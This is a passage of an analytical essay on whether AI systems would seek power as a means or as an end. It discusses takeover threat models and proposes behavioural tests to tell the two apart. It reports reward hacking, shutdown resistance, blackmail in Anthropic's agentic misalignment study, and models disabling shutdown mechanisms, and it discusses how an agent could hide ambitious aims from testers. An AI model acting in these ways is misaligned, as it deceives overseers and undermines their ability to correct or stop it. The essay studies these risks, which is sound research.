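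However, such a motive could also come from training, which selects behaviour by its results, as evolution does. Male elephants fight because fighting has helped males to reproduce, which is evidence that animals acquire the drives that selection favours. An AI could likewise acquire a drive for control if training favours control. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, describes an agent whose task was to collect apples and avoid monsters. It could also pick up shields, which protected it. After training in a world full of monsters, it went on collecting shields in a world that had none, although nobody had given it an instinct for self-defence. Collecting shields had changed from a means into an end, as collecting keys did in the keys and chests game.

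LeCun also remarked that the robot's desire to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so you can then turn it off. This applies differently to the two arguments, because a robot with a control drive would still have a reason to stay switched on.

LeCun also remarked that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. The orangutan example is weak evidence about machines, because orangutans may not plan far enough ahead to see what dominance would be good for. But if LeCun is right, a desire for control that training built into an AI would be more worrying than one the AI reasoned its way to.

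### Does caring about survival require a body?

A more radical version of the objection also rejects the coffee argument. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives essentially the same argument as Russell, but the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks an AI would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and on the outside world and aren't guaranteed to keep working.

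Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise and can overheat whenever it practises one. Such a robot would have a stake in everything it did. Today's language models have no such stake, because what they write doesn't affect whether they survive. The essay concludes that survival has to be an agent's core goal, not a subgoal.

Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to care, but the coffee robot doesn't have to care about survival in this sense to press the button. It only has to choose the action that gets the coffee delivered. The agent that hoarded shields did so without a body to maintain. Their behaviour would be just as much of a problem if we described it without the word "care".

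A machine with a real survival instinct might even be less dangerous in some ways. Di Paolo jokes that a truly autonomous robot would refuse to go to Mars because of the risk. Wanting to survive is different from wanting ever more control, and such a robot might well decline to risk its existence in a bid for power.

### Knowing what people mean

Pinker's second objection is to the many stories about dangerous AI in which a machine follows its instructions too literally. Asked to make people happy, for example, it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker finds it absurd that a machine could be smart enough to rewire brains yet misunderstand a simple request, since working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

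Language models have made this objection much stronger. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply it to language agents, programs that use a language model to think and that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. They contrast these with an older system that was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn the brick upside down. You can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and it knows that flipping the brick wouldn't count. If you tell it to open chests and explain that keys are useful for this, it will collect only the keys it needs.

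Carlsmith's figures give about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if people build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents would lower three of the probabilities behind that figure. They estimate that modest reductions would bring the total down to 1.9 per cent, and large ones to 0.05 per cent.

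Thorstad uses their argument to question whether training errors would ever be large enough to lead to a takeover. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it as causing unnecessary harm. GPT-4o also rejected collecting keys without opening any chests.

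This is good evidence against the worry that AI will misread our instructions. But a system can understand an instruction perfectly and still pursue a different goal. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluator METR, reports that several companies' models exploited bugs in the scoring code, or tampered with the task, to get impossibly high scores. The models showed awareness that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. METR concluded that the problem was not a lack of understanding. GPT-4o's answers to Thorstad are also statements about what a model would do, so they can't settle how it would act if it were rewarded for something else.

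A control drive doesn't depend on a misunderstanding either. A miser can understand that money is for spending and still hoard it. In the same way, an AI could know that a spare password was useless for its task and still want to keep it.

Understanding could still make such a drive less likely to form. The agent in the keys and chests game started with no idea what a key was for. A language model already knows what keys are for, and it also has a concept of what the user wants, which training can turn into a motive. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a similar point about "honesty" and "helpfulness". A model can know what these words mean without being motivated by them, but learning the concepts so early may matter. The objection therefore weakens the case that training will produce a control drive, but it gives little reason to think that understanding would remove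 one that had already formed.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the possibility that the language model inside an agent has goals of its own. They think the model would struggle to pursue those goals. Nobody tells it that its answers are steering an agent, and it doesn't learn while the agent is running. It could follow a long-term plan only by writing the plan into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

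This was a reasonable description of many language agents in 2023. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train models on the kinds of tasks they will do as agents, so a model may acquire a drive before anyone writes down a goal for it. A control drive can also operate through plans written in plain English. Most people who read "Request administrator access in case we need it later" would find it sensible.

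The argument from power as a means still applies, but in a different form. An AI that understood its instructions would be much less likely to pursue a ridiculous goal by accident. But if it had some other ambitious goal, or its user gave it one, it would still have reason to seek power, and its understanding of people would help it do so.

### When seeking power is worth it

Even an AI that wants power may have better options than trying to seize it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith lists what would have to be true for an AI to make a rational attempt to take over the world:

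1. It has enough agency. It can make plans, its behaviour really does come from planning, it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and taking over is one of the plans it considers.
2. It has a suitable motive. It cares about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
3. It has an incentive. It prefers its best plan for taking over to its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without taking over.

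Writers on AI risk have often neglected the incentive. Carlsmith illustrated it in 2025 with an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how she feels about lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed and how much she dreads being caught. For an agent that weighs outcomes by their probability, an attempt makes sense only if

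p × (value of success − cost of what it takes to succeed) + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of the best benign alternative

where p is the probability of success.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects in Quanta Magazine that a person fetching you a coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the resources in the world. In Carlsmith's framework, this is because the plan probably never occurs to them, and they would reject it if it did, since it offers almost no benefit and a great deal of trouble. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants a single paperclip and is 99.9 per cent sure it has made one. If a failed takeover would mean losing the paperclip, the AI should attempt one only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent.

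Carlsmith concludes that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI could ignore the cost of failure and could probably find a way to take over that its inhibitions didn't rule out. For example, an AI with a rule against lying might deceive people in ways it didn't classify as lying. For less powerful systems, Carlsmith wrote in the discussion below the post, there is no very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking, only a list of problems that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. One commenter was more pessimistic and expected AI systems to share so few of our values that the best benign alternative to takeover would be worth almost nothing to them.

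The framework is designed for AIs that seek power as a means. In 2024 Carlsmith called stories in which an AI values power for its own sake "much less central". In 2025 he described them as a real possibility, but said they require a different argument, based on how AI systems acquire their motives. Most of the conditions still apply to an agent that wants control as an end, but some are easier to meet.

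An agent with a control drive is less likely to overlook a chance to gain power, and it needs less time. If a coding task is due in ten minutes, an agent that cares only about the task gains nothing by hacking into more computers unless it can get them and use them before the deadline. An agent with a control drive might want them anyway, as long as it cared about having them afterwards. The drive would not change how much planning and persistence a takeover requires, or its chance of success.

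Wanting control as an end can change the incentive a great deal, mainly because that desire may have no limit. Suppose a control-maximiser would have 100 times as much control after a takeover as it could get by cooperating, and none if the attempt failed. It should try if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. But an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would make the same calculation if its paperclips depended on its power in the same way. The incentive is this strong because the goal is unlimited, not because control is the end. An agent satisfied with a few extra permissions has as little reason to take over the world as one that wants a single paperclip.

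Failure may be worse for a control-maximiser than for an agent with a task. If people switch off a coffee robot, somebody else can still fetch the coffee, but if they switch off a control-maximiser, nobody else can achieve its goal, because that goal is its own control. Winning a destructive war would also leave it with much less to operate and observe, even if it did not mind the suffering. Carlsmith compares this to taking over a kingdom by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland.

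Inhibitions restrain an agent equally whichever way it wants power, though a control-maximiser has none.

### Trade or conflict

In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, Matthew Barnett bases his case largely on the value of the best benign alternative. He accepts that future AI systems may be agents with goals very different from ours and may be more capable than people, but he expects most of them to prefer trade to violence. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips.

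A violent takeover, by contrast, would be risky and require a lot of resources. Humans would resist it, as would any AI systems whose plans it threatened, and a failed attempt could end with the AI shut down. Barnett doubts that all AI systems would unite against all humans, and thinks a future war would more likely have humans and AIs on each side. He also points out that people already live among others who don't fully share their values, and that most do not try to conquer one another.

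Barnett's argument goes beyond the difficulty of takeover. As takeover becomes easier, its advantage over compromise may also shrink, so an AI that could take over might still calculate that doing so would leave it slightly worse off than compromising.

The argument depends on people having something to offer. *AGI and war* responds that war is usually not worth it today because it destroys people, who are the most valuable resource. That would change if machines could do people's work. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. But the law only shows that trading can be better than not trading, not that it is better than taking the other country's land. Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the law didn't guarantee that horses would escape the glue factory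 once cars arrived.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that bargaining between humans and AI systems can fail even when a trade would benefit both sides, because each side may misjudge the other's strength or be unable to trust its promises.

Another commenter pointed out that an AI could take over without breaking the law or starting a war, perhaps by spreading an ideology so persuasive that people willingly handed over control. Barnett conceded that his argument did not cover a lawful and peaceful takeover.

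This gap matters more if control is the end. A paperclip maximiser that grows rich will eventually turn its wealth into paperclips. A control-maximiser would also gain from trade, because it could buy computers, sensors and factories and legally run them. But it would keep accumulating them, and would have reason to influence the laws that limited what it could own. Barnett's argument gives both kinds of agent a reason to avoid violence as long as others can inflict serious losses in response, but it gives a control-maximiser no reason to stop acquiring power.

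The table compares how the objections discussed so far affect the two arguments. Those near the top apply mainly to the argument from power as a means, those in the middle mainly to the argument from control as an end, and those at the bottom to both.

| Objection | Power as a means | Control as an end |
|---|---|---|
| Useful power may not be worth pursuing | Serious, unless we know what else the agent values | The agent wants control, but perhaps not very strongly |
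| Counting possible goals proves little | Serious for anyone who relies on the count | No effect |
| Random desires don't favour survival or resources | Weakens it, but on unrealistic assumptions | No effect |
| No measure of power can rank every option | Limits predictions unless near-absolute power is within reach | No effect on a control-maximiser |
| An agent could retreat into Dreamland | Undermines simple counts of states | Might divert a literal maximiser, but not make it harmless |
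| Modest goals need little power | Serious for limited or short-term goals | Little effect, unless the drive is limited too |
| Power must be power to do something | No effect | Fails, because an agent can consistently prefer more options |
| Machines have no evolved instincts | Fails, because survival helps with most goals | Requires an explanation of where the drive comes from |
| Seeking unneeded control wastes effort in training | No effect | Probably the most serious objection |
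| Training could instil some other proxy | Little effect | Makes a control drive less likely |
| Varied training favours wanting reward | Little effect, since power can help to get reward | Makes a control drive less likely |
| Language models understand what people mean | Rules out many misreadings, but not unwanted goals | Makes a drive less likely to form, but wouldn't remove one |
| Caring about survival requires a body | Little effect on predicted behaviour | Little effect on predicted behaviour |
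| Habits may stay in their context | Weakens it | Weakens it |
| Taking power is risky and costly | Serious, unless takeover is easy | Serious, but an unlimited desire can justify long odds |
| Trade beats conflict | Weakens the case for violence, but not for peaceful takeover | The same, and the agent never has enough |

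## Telling the two apart by behaviour

An AI system that buys more computing power than it needs may want control for its own sake, or it may just be careful. Gwern Branwen raised this objection to Alexander Turner's argument that training could leave an AI wanting power as an end. Turner had predicted that AI agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions had already come true, and neither required an AI to want power as an end.

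Gwern argues that an AI working for billions of unpredictable people can't foresee what it will need, so it makes sense for it to keep some savings and a little spare computing power, even if it can't say what for. People are right to buy insurance even though most policies never pay out. An agent that gave up whenever something cost slightly more than usual would serve any purpose badly.

Gwern also doubted that it matters whether some part of the network "wants" power for itself. Every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. We could say that a muscle desires to contract when a nerve signals it, but the movement still serves some other purpose.

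Turner's reply, known only from another reader's paraphrase, was that Gwern had the claim backwards. On this account, the AI as a whole desires power, and the parts of its network are machinery without desires of their own. The AI seeks power "just 'cuz", and the parts are not carrying out a broader plan that happens to require it.

Gwern and Turner disagree mainly about mechanism. Gwern describes a rule of thumb that exists because reserves often help, while Turner describes a motive that no longer depends on whether they help. In everyday work, either would lead an AI to keep spare computing power. But suppose the AI learns that its reserve will vanish at midnight and that nobody could need it before then. A prudent agent would stop paying for the reserve, while an agent with Turner's motive would still have some reason to keep it. So the two mechanisms predict different behaviour only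 in situations that rarely come up unless somebody arranges them.

A third reader suggested that an AI might seek too much power because seeking power had worked so often before. This could be a habit, with no plan or desire behind it. Habit is probably the best explanation when an AI routinely buys slightly too much computing power, but a poor one when an AI finds new ways to gain access after the old ones stop working.

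### A test at the last step

A made-up example shows when an agent that seeks power as a means would behave differently from one that seeks it as an end. An agent starts with 1 unit of resources and has four steps. At each step it can either double its holdings or spend them all on its goal.

| Step | Agent that wants resources as a means | Control-maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles to 2 | Doubles to 2 |
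| 2 | Doubles to 4 | Doubles to 4 |
| 3 | Doubles to 8 | Doubles to 8 |
| 4 | Spends 8 on its goal | Doubles to 16 |

The two agents act identically for three steps. At the fourth step, the instrumental agent has to spend its resources or they will have been useless, while the control-maximiser spends nothing and ends with 16 units.

Without a deadline, the two agents may never behave differently. Whenever the instrumental agent considers using its resources, it could have twice as much to use by waiting one more step. Waiting still increases the expected amount if there is a moderate risk of being shut down. With a 10 per cent risk per step, for example, it multiplies the expected amount by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that reasoned this way at every step would never start pursuing its goal, and nobody could tell it from a control-maximiser by watching.

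The agents would behave differently once growth slowed. If holdings grew by 5 per cent per step and the risk stayed at 10 per cent, each step of waiting would multiply the expected amount by 0.945, so the instrumental agent should spend at once. A tester could therefore learn more from an agent that has run out of good investments than from one that is still growing quickly.

The agent's beliefs also matter. If it thinks a fifth step is more likely than not, it should double again at the fourth for the sake of its goal. A control-maximiser might spend the 8 units at the fourth step if it expected the testers to reward good behaviour with greater resources later.

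An agent with a weak control drive would also pass. Suppose it values each unit spent on its goal at 1 and each unit it still holds at the end at *w*. Spending its 8 units is worth 8 and doubling them is worth 16*w*, so the agent spends whenever *w* is below 0.5. The test can detect a control-maximiser, but not a desire for control that is less than half as strong, per unit, as the desire to achieve the goal.

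### When a small bonus for the means takes over

A desire too weak to show up at the last step can still determine what an agent does, if the agent values having the means at every moment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a theorem about a world with three states:

- **The common state** has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, and otherwise stays where it is.
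- **The instrumental state** has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there for as long as it likes or move on.
- **The terminal state** has a large reward, M. It always leads back to the common state.

We can think of these as waiting for a permit, holding it for a fee of 1 per day, and using it to complete a valuable job. The best policy is always to move on. The worst is to get the permit and keep it forever, which earns −1 per day.

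Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and then one in each of the others. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step.

The permit's value is very different from the reward for holding it. Marklund and colleagues define the value of a state as the total reward, above the long-run average, that an agent following the best policy can expect from there. With the common state's value set at 0, the instrumental state has a value of 97.06 and the terminal state 99.03. The permit costs money to hold, but its value is high because the job is one step away.

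A reward function conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. (The definition also allows the mixture to be shifted or rescaled, which doesn't affect which policy is best.) The table shows what happens to an agent that maximises the mistaken reward.

| Degree of conflation | Mistaken reward per step for staying in the instrumental state | Mistaken reward per step for always moving on | What the agent does | True reward per step |
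|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | Moves on | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.99 | Moves on | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.94 | 1.00 | Stays forever | −1 |

The switch comes at slightly over 2 per cent. Three per cent of 97 is about 2.9, which leaves nearly 2 per step after the fee of 1. The job is worth 100, but the agent can do it only about once in 102 steps, so the job adds about 1 per step.

According to the theorem, this can happen at any degree of conflation if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof in the longer version by Marklund and colleagues implies that with a conflation of 1 per cent, and so a reward function that is 99 per cent correct, the agent follows the worst possible policy if M is above 90,000 and ε is below 1/300.

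Mistakes of this kind can arise when an AI system learns a reward function from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables more or she may be thinking of her health. In a common training method, people compare short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that they judge only what happens in each clip. If they also consider what is likely to happen afterwards, the system learns some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it learns the value alone when each clip contains just one move. In the permit example, an M above about 1.01 is then enough to produce the worst policy.

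Experiments provide some evidence that the problem is real. In experiments from 2018 that Marklund and colleagues discuss, agents played Atari games using learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung. In 1998, other researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving.

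The theorem applies to an agent that perfectly maximises an incorrect reward function, whereas Turner's argument is about motives that an AI might learn even from a correct one. The arithmetic would be the same if the mixture were in the agent's own goals, but the theorem gives no reason to expect training to put it there. The theorem also covers only this one small world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar results wherever the end can be reached only rarely and the means is easy to keep but unrewarding in itself, but they leave the general case to future work. They also say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real systems exactly.

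Even so, the example shows that whether behaviour reveals a weak control drive can depend on when the agent values its holdings. If the agent valued them only at the end, its behaviour would never reveal the drive, but if it valued them at every step, the drive would show as soon as the agent got the permit and didn't use it.

### Making the goal worthless

Psychologists have a similar problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food, or just because the lever is there. In the 1980s, Adams, Dickinson and others began to separate the two explanations with a procedure called outcome devaluation. *Place vs. Response Learning* says that experimenters usually give the rat the food together with an injection that makes it ill. If the rat later stops pressing the lever, it had been pressing for the food. If it carries on, researchers usually call the behaviour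 a habit.

A gentler method is to let the animal have its fill of the reward before the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. They had 45 minutes of free access to that flavour before one test and to a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. The lever delivered nothing during either test, because the mice could have learned from any drink they received, and the test would no longer have shown what was driving them at the start.

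In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, 14 healthy participants also turned away from an option once its outcome had lost its value. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless. The patients also knew less about which response led to which outcome, so they may have kept responding because they lacked this knowledge, not because their habits were unusually strong.

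This is a general weakness of the test. Carrying on after devaluation shows that the agent isn't working for the outcome, but doesn't show what is driving it. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner (a different Turner) and Balleine (2023) argue that researchers also need positive evidence of habit. They trained rats to make a different response to each of two signals and rewarded both responses with the same food. After the food lost its value, the rats still matched each response to its signal, which suggests that the signals were controlling their behaviour.

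A desire for control would also survive devaluation, because the agent would be working for the access itself, not the task. We would therefore need several tests to distinguish a plan, a habit and a control drive. This table extends the logic of the animal experiments to an AI that keeps collecting passwords.

| What changes | Passwords as a means | Passwords as a habit | Control as an end |
|---|---|---|---|
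| The agent learns that access will not help with any other goal | Stops | Carries on in familiar settings | Carries on |
| The usual way of getting passwords fails, but an unfamiliar way exists | Uses it only if access would help | Probably doesn't use it | Uses it |
| The agent learns that the passwords no longer open anything | Stops | Carries on in familiar settings | Stops |

The last row matters because a control drive has an object of its own. An agent that wants control should lose interest in a password that gives it none, just as a miser should lose interest in a coin that turns out to be fake. (An agent that had come to love passwords themselves would carry on, but that would be a different and less worrying desire.)

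Access is much harder to devalue than food. A rat that has gone off a certain food has little other use for it, but an AI that no longer cares about today's task may expect access to help with tomorrow's. Gwern's objection therefore applies here too. If an agent with other goals kept its access after one task became worthless, that would not show that it wanted access as an end. A better test would make the access expire at the end of the task and ensure that the agent knows this.

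### Paying for the right to decide

Devaluation shows whether a desire survives, but not how strong it is. Economists have measured the strength of a similar desire in people. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tests whether people value the right to make a decision beyond what it helps them get.

Someone who makes a decision can often get a better result, so asking people what they would pay for the right to make it would not answer this. The experiment therefore had two parts. In the first, a participant could keep the right to choose a project and the effort to put into it, or hand that right to a partner. More effort meant a better chance of success. The participant stated the least effort from the partner that would make handing over the right acceptable. This answer defined two gambles, one from keeping the right and one from handing it over at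 that minimum effort, which should have been equally attractive to the participant.

In the second part, participants put a price on the same gambles with no decision attached. Suppose someone valued the gamble from keeping the right at $10 and the gamble from giving it up at $12. They had treated the two as equal when the right to decide was at stake, so the right itself must have been worth $2 to them. Most participants placed a positive value on the right itself.

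The method has a big advantage over the last-step test, because a small desire for control shows up as a small price instead of going undetected. But it doesn't show why people pay. They might enjoy being in charge or dislike depending on others. Either would count as valuing the right for its own sake, but only the first looks much like a desire for ever more control.

We could offer an AI agent a similar trade. Suppose a task is worth 100 points, and administrator access would raise the agent's chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent. As a means, the access is worth 10 points. If the agent would give up to 13 points for it, the extra 3 could be the value it places on access for its own sake. The agent might instead have overestimated how much the access would help, so the testers would have to tell it the odds or, as in the human experiment, have it value the resulting gambles separately.

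This works only if the agent cares about points. An agent that cared only about control would give up all 100 points for access it could keep. But it might give up none for access that was about to expire, if a few minutes of control wouldn't give it more control later.

### What an AI version would need

Researchers can copy AI systems, which is a great advantage in experiments. Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment in which one copy of an agent is trained briefly and an identical copy is trained at length. The researchers then make the outcome worthless, either by changing the reward without telling the copies or by telling them the outcome is now worthless, and test both without feedback. Any difference in their behaviour must come from the amount of training.

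To look for a control drive, researchers would need to vary what training teaches a model about control. They could train one copy of the model on tasks where gaining access usually leads to success, and a second copy on tasks where it gains access and succeeds just as often, but access has no effect on success. If only the first copy later gave something up to get useless access, the likely cause would be its experience of access as a means to success.

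A language model's behaviour is especially hard to interpret because the model has read so much. A model asked to play an AI agent might hoard passwords because AI agents do that in stories. Schulz and Scheuber face the same problem with models that seem anxious or depressed, and suggest a comparison with a "told copy", which is the model from before the training, given a description of the training to read. If the told copy also hoarded passwords, the behaviour would not be good evidence that training had created a drive. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies of psychiatric or similar states in machines, and none of those on text-trained models had ruled out the possibility that the model was drawing on what it had read.

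An agent may also fail to let go of control because it lacks the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure can have this cause. For example, an agent that doubles its holdings at the fourth step may have lost count. Persistence is ambiguous too, because a language model that has given the same answer many times can get stuck in a loop. For this reason, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that counting how often a model repeats a measurement doesn't distinguish habit from deliberate effort. Testers would therefore have to check that the agent could give up its access when told to, and that it understood when the task ended.

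Part of such a test already exists. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language-model agents pursue profit temporarily as a step towards cutting emissions, then checked whether they returned to the original goal. This resembles the last-step test, except that the agents had instructions to switch. The match would be closer if the agents had learned during training that profit was useful and then had to notice for themselves that they no longer needed it.

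### Aims hidden behind shared subgoals

Outside an experiment, an agent may rarely face a choice that reveals its final goal. The instrumental goals that serve the most final goals reveal the least about which final goal an agent has. Someone who buys a cello probably wants to play music, but someone who saves money could want almost anything. Resources that are easy to exchange are especially uninformative, because an agent can acquire whichever is easiest to get and convert it later.

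Suppose we think there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent in the four-step example is a control-maximiser. After three doublings the chance is still 1 per cent, because either kind of agent would have doubled each time. Now suppose that an agent with an ordinary goal gathers resources at 95 per cent of its steps and spends some at the rest, while a control-maximiser gathers them at 99 per cent. Each gathering step multiplies the odds that the agent is a control-maximiser by only 1.04, so we would have to see about 110 in a row before the chance reached 50 per cent.

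An agent might also hide its aim deliberately. If people punished it for one way of gaining resources, it could copy the methods of an agent they trusted and gain resources that were just as useful to it. Training against visible signs of ambition could therefore change how an agent gathers power without changing what it wants the power for.

A control-maximiser would find this kind of concealment unusually easy, because its final goal is something other agents pursue as a means. An agent that secretly wants paperclips must eventually make some, which will look odd, but a control-maximiser never has to take such a revealing step. The only sign would be that it never used its control for anything else, and it could always explain the delay by saying it wasn't ready yet.

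Behaviour still rules out some aims, because what an agent is willing to damage is evidence of what it values. An agent that cared about a river, for example, would be unlikely to poison it to earn money. This helps less in detecting a drive for control alongside ordinary values, because an agent with both might protect the river too.

Researchers may therefore have to look inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives the same reason, that a system with the wrong goals could behave well when it was useful to. The paper uses simple programs called probes to read information about an agent's goal from the activity in its network. Finding such information would not by itself show whether the agent wanted something as a means or an end, since a planner must represent both.

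An intervention could be more revealing. Schulz and Scheuber suggest silencing the pathway that links a cue directly to a habitual response, to see whether the agent then considers the outcome's value. To test for a control drive, researchers could silence whatever links the task with access. An agent that wanted access only for the task should then stop seeking access, while one that wanted control as an end should continue. But this would work only if the two motives were in separate parts of the network, and they might not be.

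## What experiments on current models show

Researchers have tested whether current AI models resist shutdown, take access nobody gave them or express a preference for power. Most of these tests show only that a model will sometimes seek power. Few show whether it seeks power as a means or as an end, because few include a condition in which power would not help the model achieve any other goal.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

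In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message told the model that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed to comply with shutdown, o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs and GPT-5 in 0 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent.

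According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade's researchers considered both survival behaviour and unclear instructions as explanations, but thought these could not fully explain the resistance. The basic experiment can't distinguish between them. Shutdown would have stopped the model from finishing the maths problems, so a model whose only goal was to solve them had a reason to resist, just as the coffee robot did.

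Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with better controls. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini let the shutdown happen at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message arrives during the task | 7% |
| Same, but the instructions warn Gemini in advance and tell it to comply | 84% |
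| Same, but the instructions say shutdown matters more than the task | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early. Gemini therefore complied immediately in 7 per cent of runs, but it didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93 per cent.

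The last condition is close to a last-step test. Once Gemini had submitted its answers, it no longer needed to keep running for the maths task, but an agent that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 runs, and neither did o3 or o4-mini in 500 runs each. Gemini's true rate of resistance in that setting is therefore probably below 0.3 per cent.

This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, but a weak one could have gone undetected if a stronger tendency to follow instructions outweighed it. Gemini may also have treated the shutdown as if nothing was at stake. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply with the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Survival is also only one part of control. A model that had learned to collect permissions might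 still not resist a shutdown at the end of a job.

In the comments, a reader objected that the original result was still worrying because the models had worked out that staying on was useful, which is how instrumental convergence is supposed to begin. Clearer instructions, the reader argued, merely gave them a stronger reason to comply. A member of the team replied that a model might avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, or because training had made it preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the first explanation, together with a tendency to follow instructions, accounted for all the results. The reader answered that the first was what he had been worried about all along. Neither claimed that the models valued staying on as an end.

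Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from the shutdown tests. They used a single harmless task, and once the instructions were explicit, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

### A threat with no conflict of goals

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (2025) separated two reasons for resisting replacement. Sixteen models each played an email agent at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the agent learned that an executive was about to shut it down, that the company's new direction conflicted with the agent's goal, and that the executive was having an affair. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

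An agent could blackmail the executive in this version purely to protect its goal. The more informative version removed that conflict. The company still planned to replace the agent, but with a better model that had the same goal. An agent that cared only about its goal should welcome this successor, but one that valued its own control would still lose that control by being replaced.

Some models still blackmailed the executive. This is the most direct evidence in these studies for something like survival as an end, but it has other explanations. Some models wrote that "self-preservation is critical", but others doubted that the replacement shared their goal, which is an instrumental reason to resist. The models may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened AI. Anthropic had deliberately limited the models' choices (Fortune, 2025), so blackmail may have looked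 like the expected move.

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* repeated the experiment with smaller models and, for three of them, tested each pressure separately, with 100 runs per condition.

| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and goal conflict | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

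This is roughly what we would expect if the models wanted to survive only as a means to their goals. Such an agent would care about being replaced if its successor would pursue a different goal, and it would have less urgent reason to act on a conflict with the company's goal if nobody was about to switch it off. But the figures don't rule out a weak survival drive. A model that is reluctant to blackmail people may do so only under two pressures together, and one of them could be a desire to survive.

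Later work also suggests that much of the behaviour depended on the assigned goal. Fortune (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind team saw self-preserving sabotage almost disappear when prompts did not stress the goal's importance. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have been less sensitive to that emphasis.

The same article describes an experiment in which models protected other models from shutdown, although the prompts did not stress any goal. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had previously had good interactions. Saving another model doesn't obviously give the rescuer more control, so neither argument predicts this behavior very well. Some apparent self-preservation could come from a more general reluctance to let AI systems be shut down, which models might have learned from their training text.

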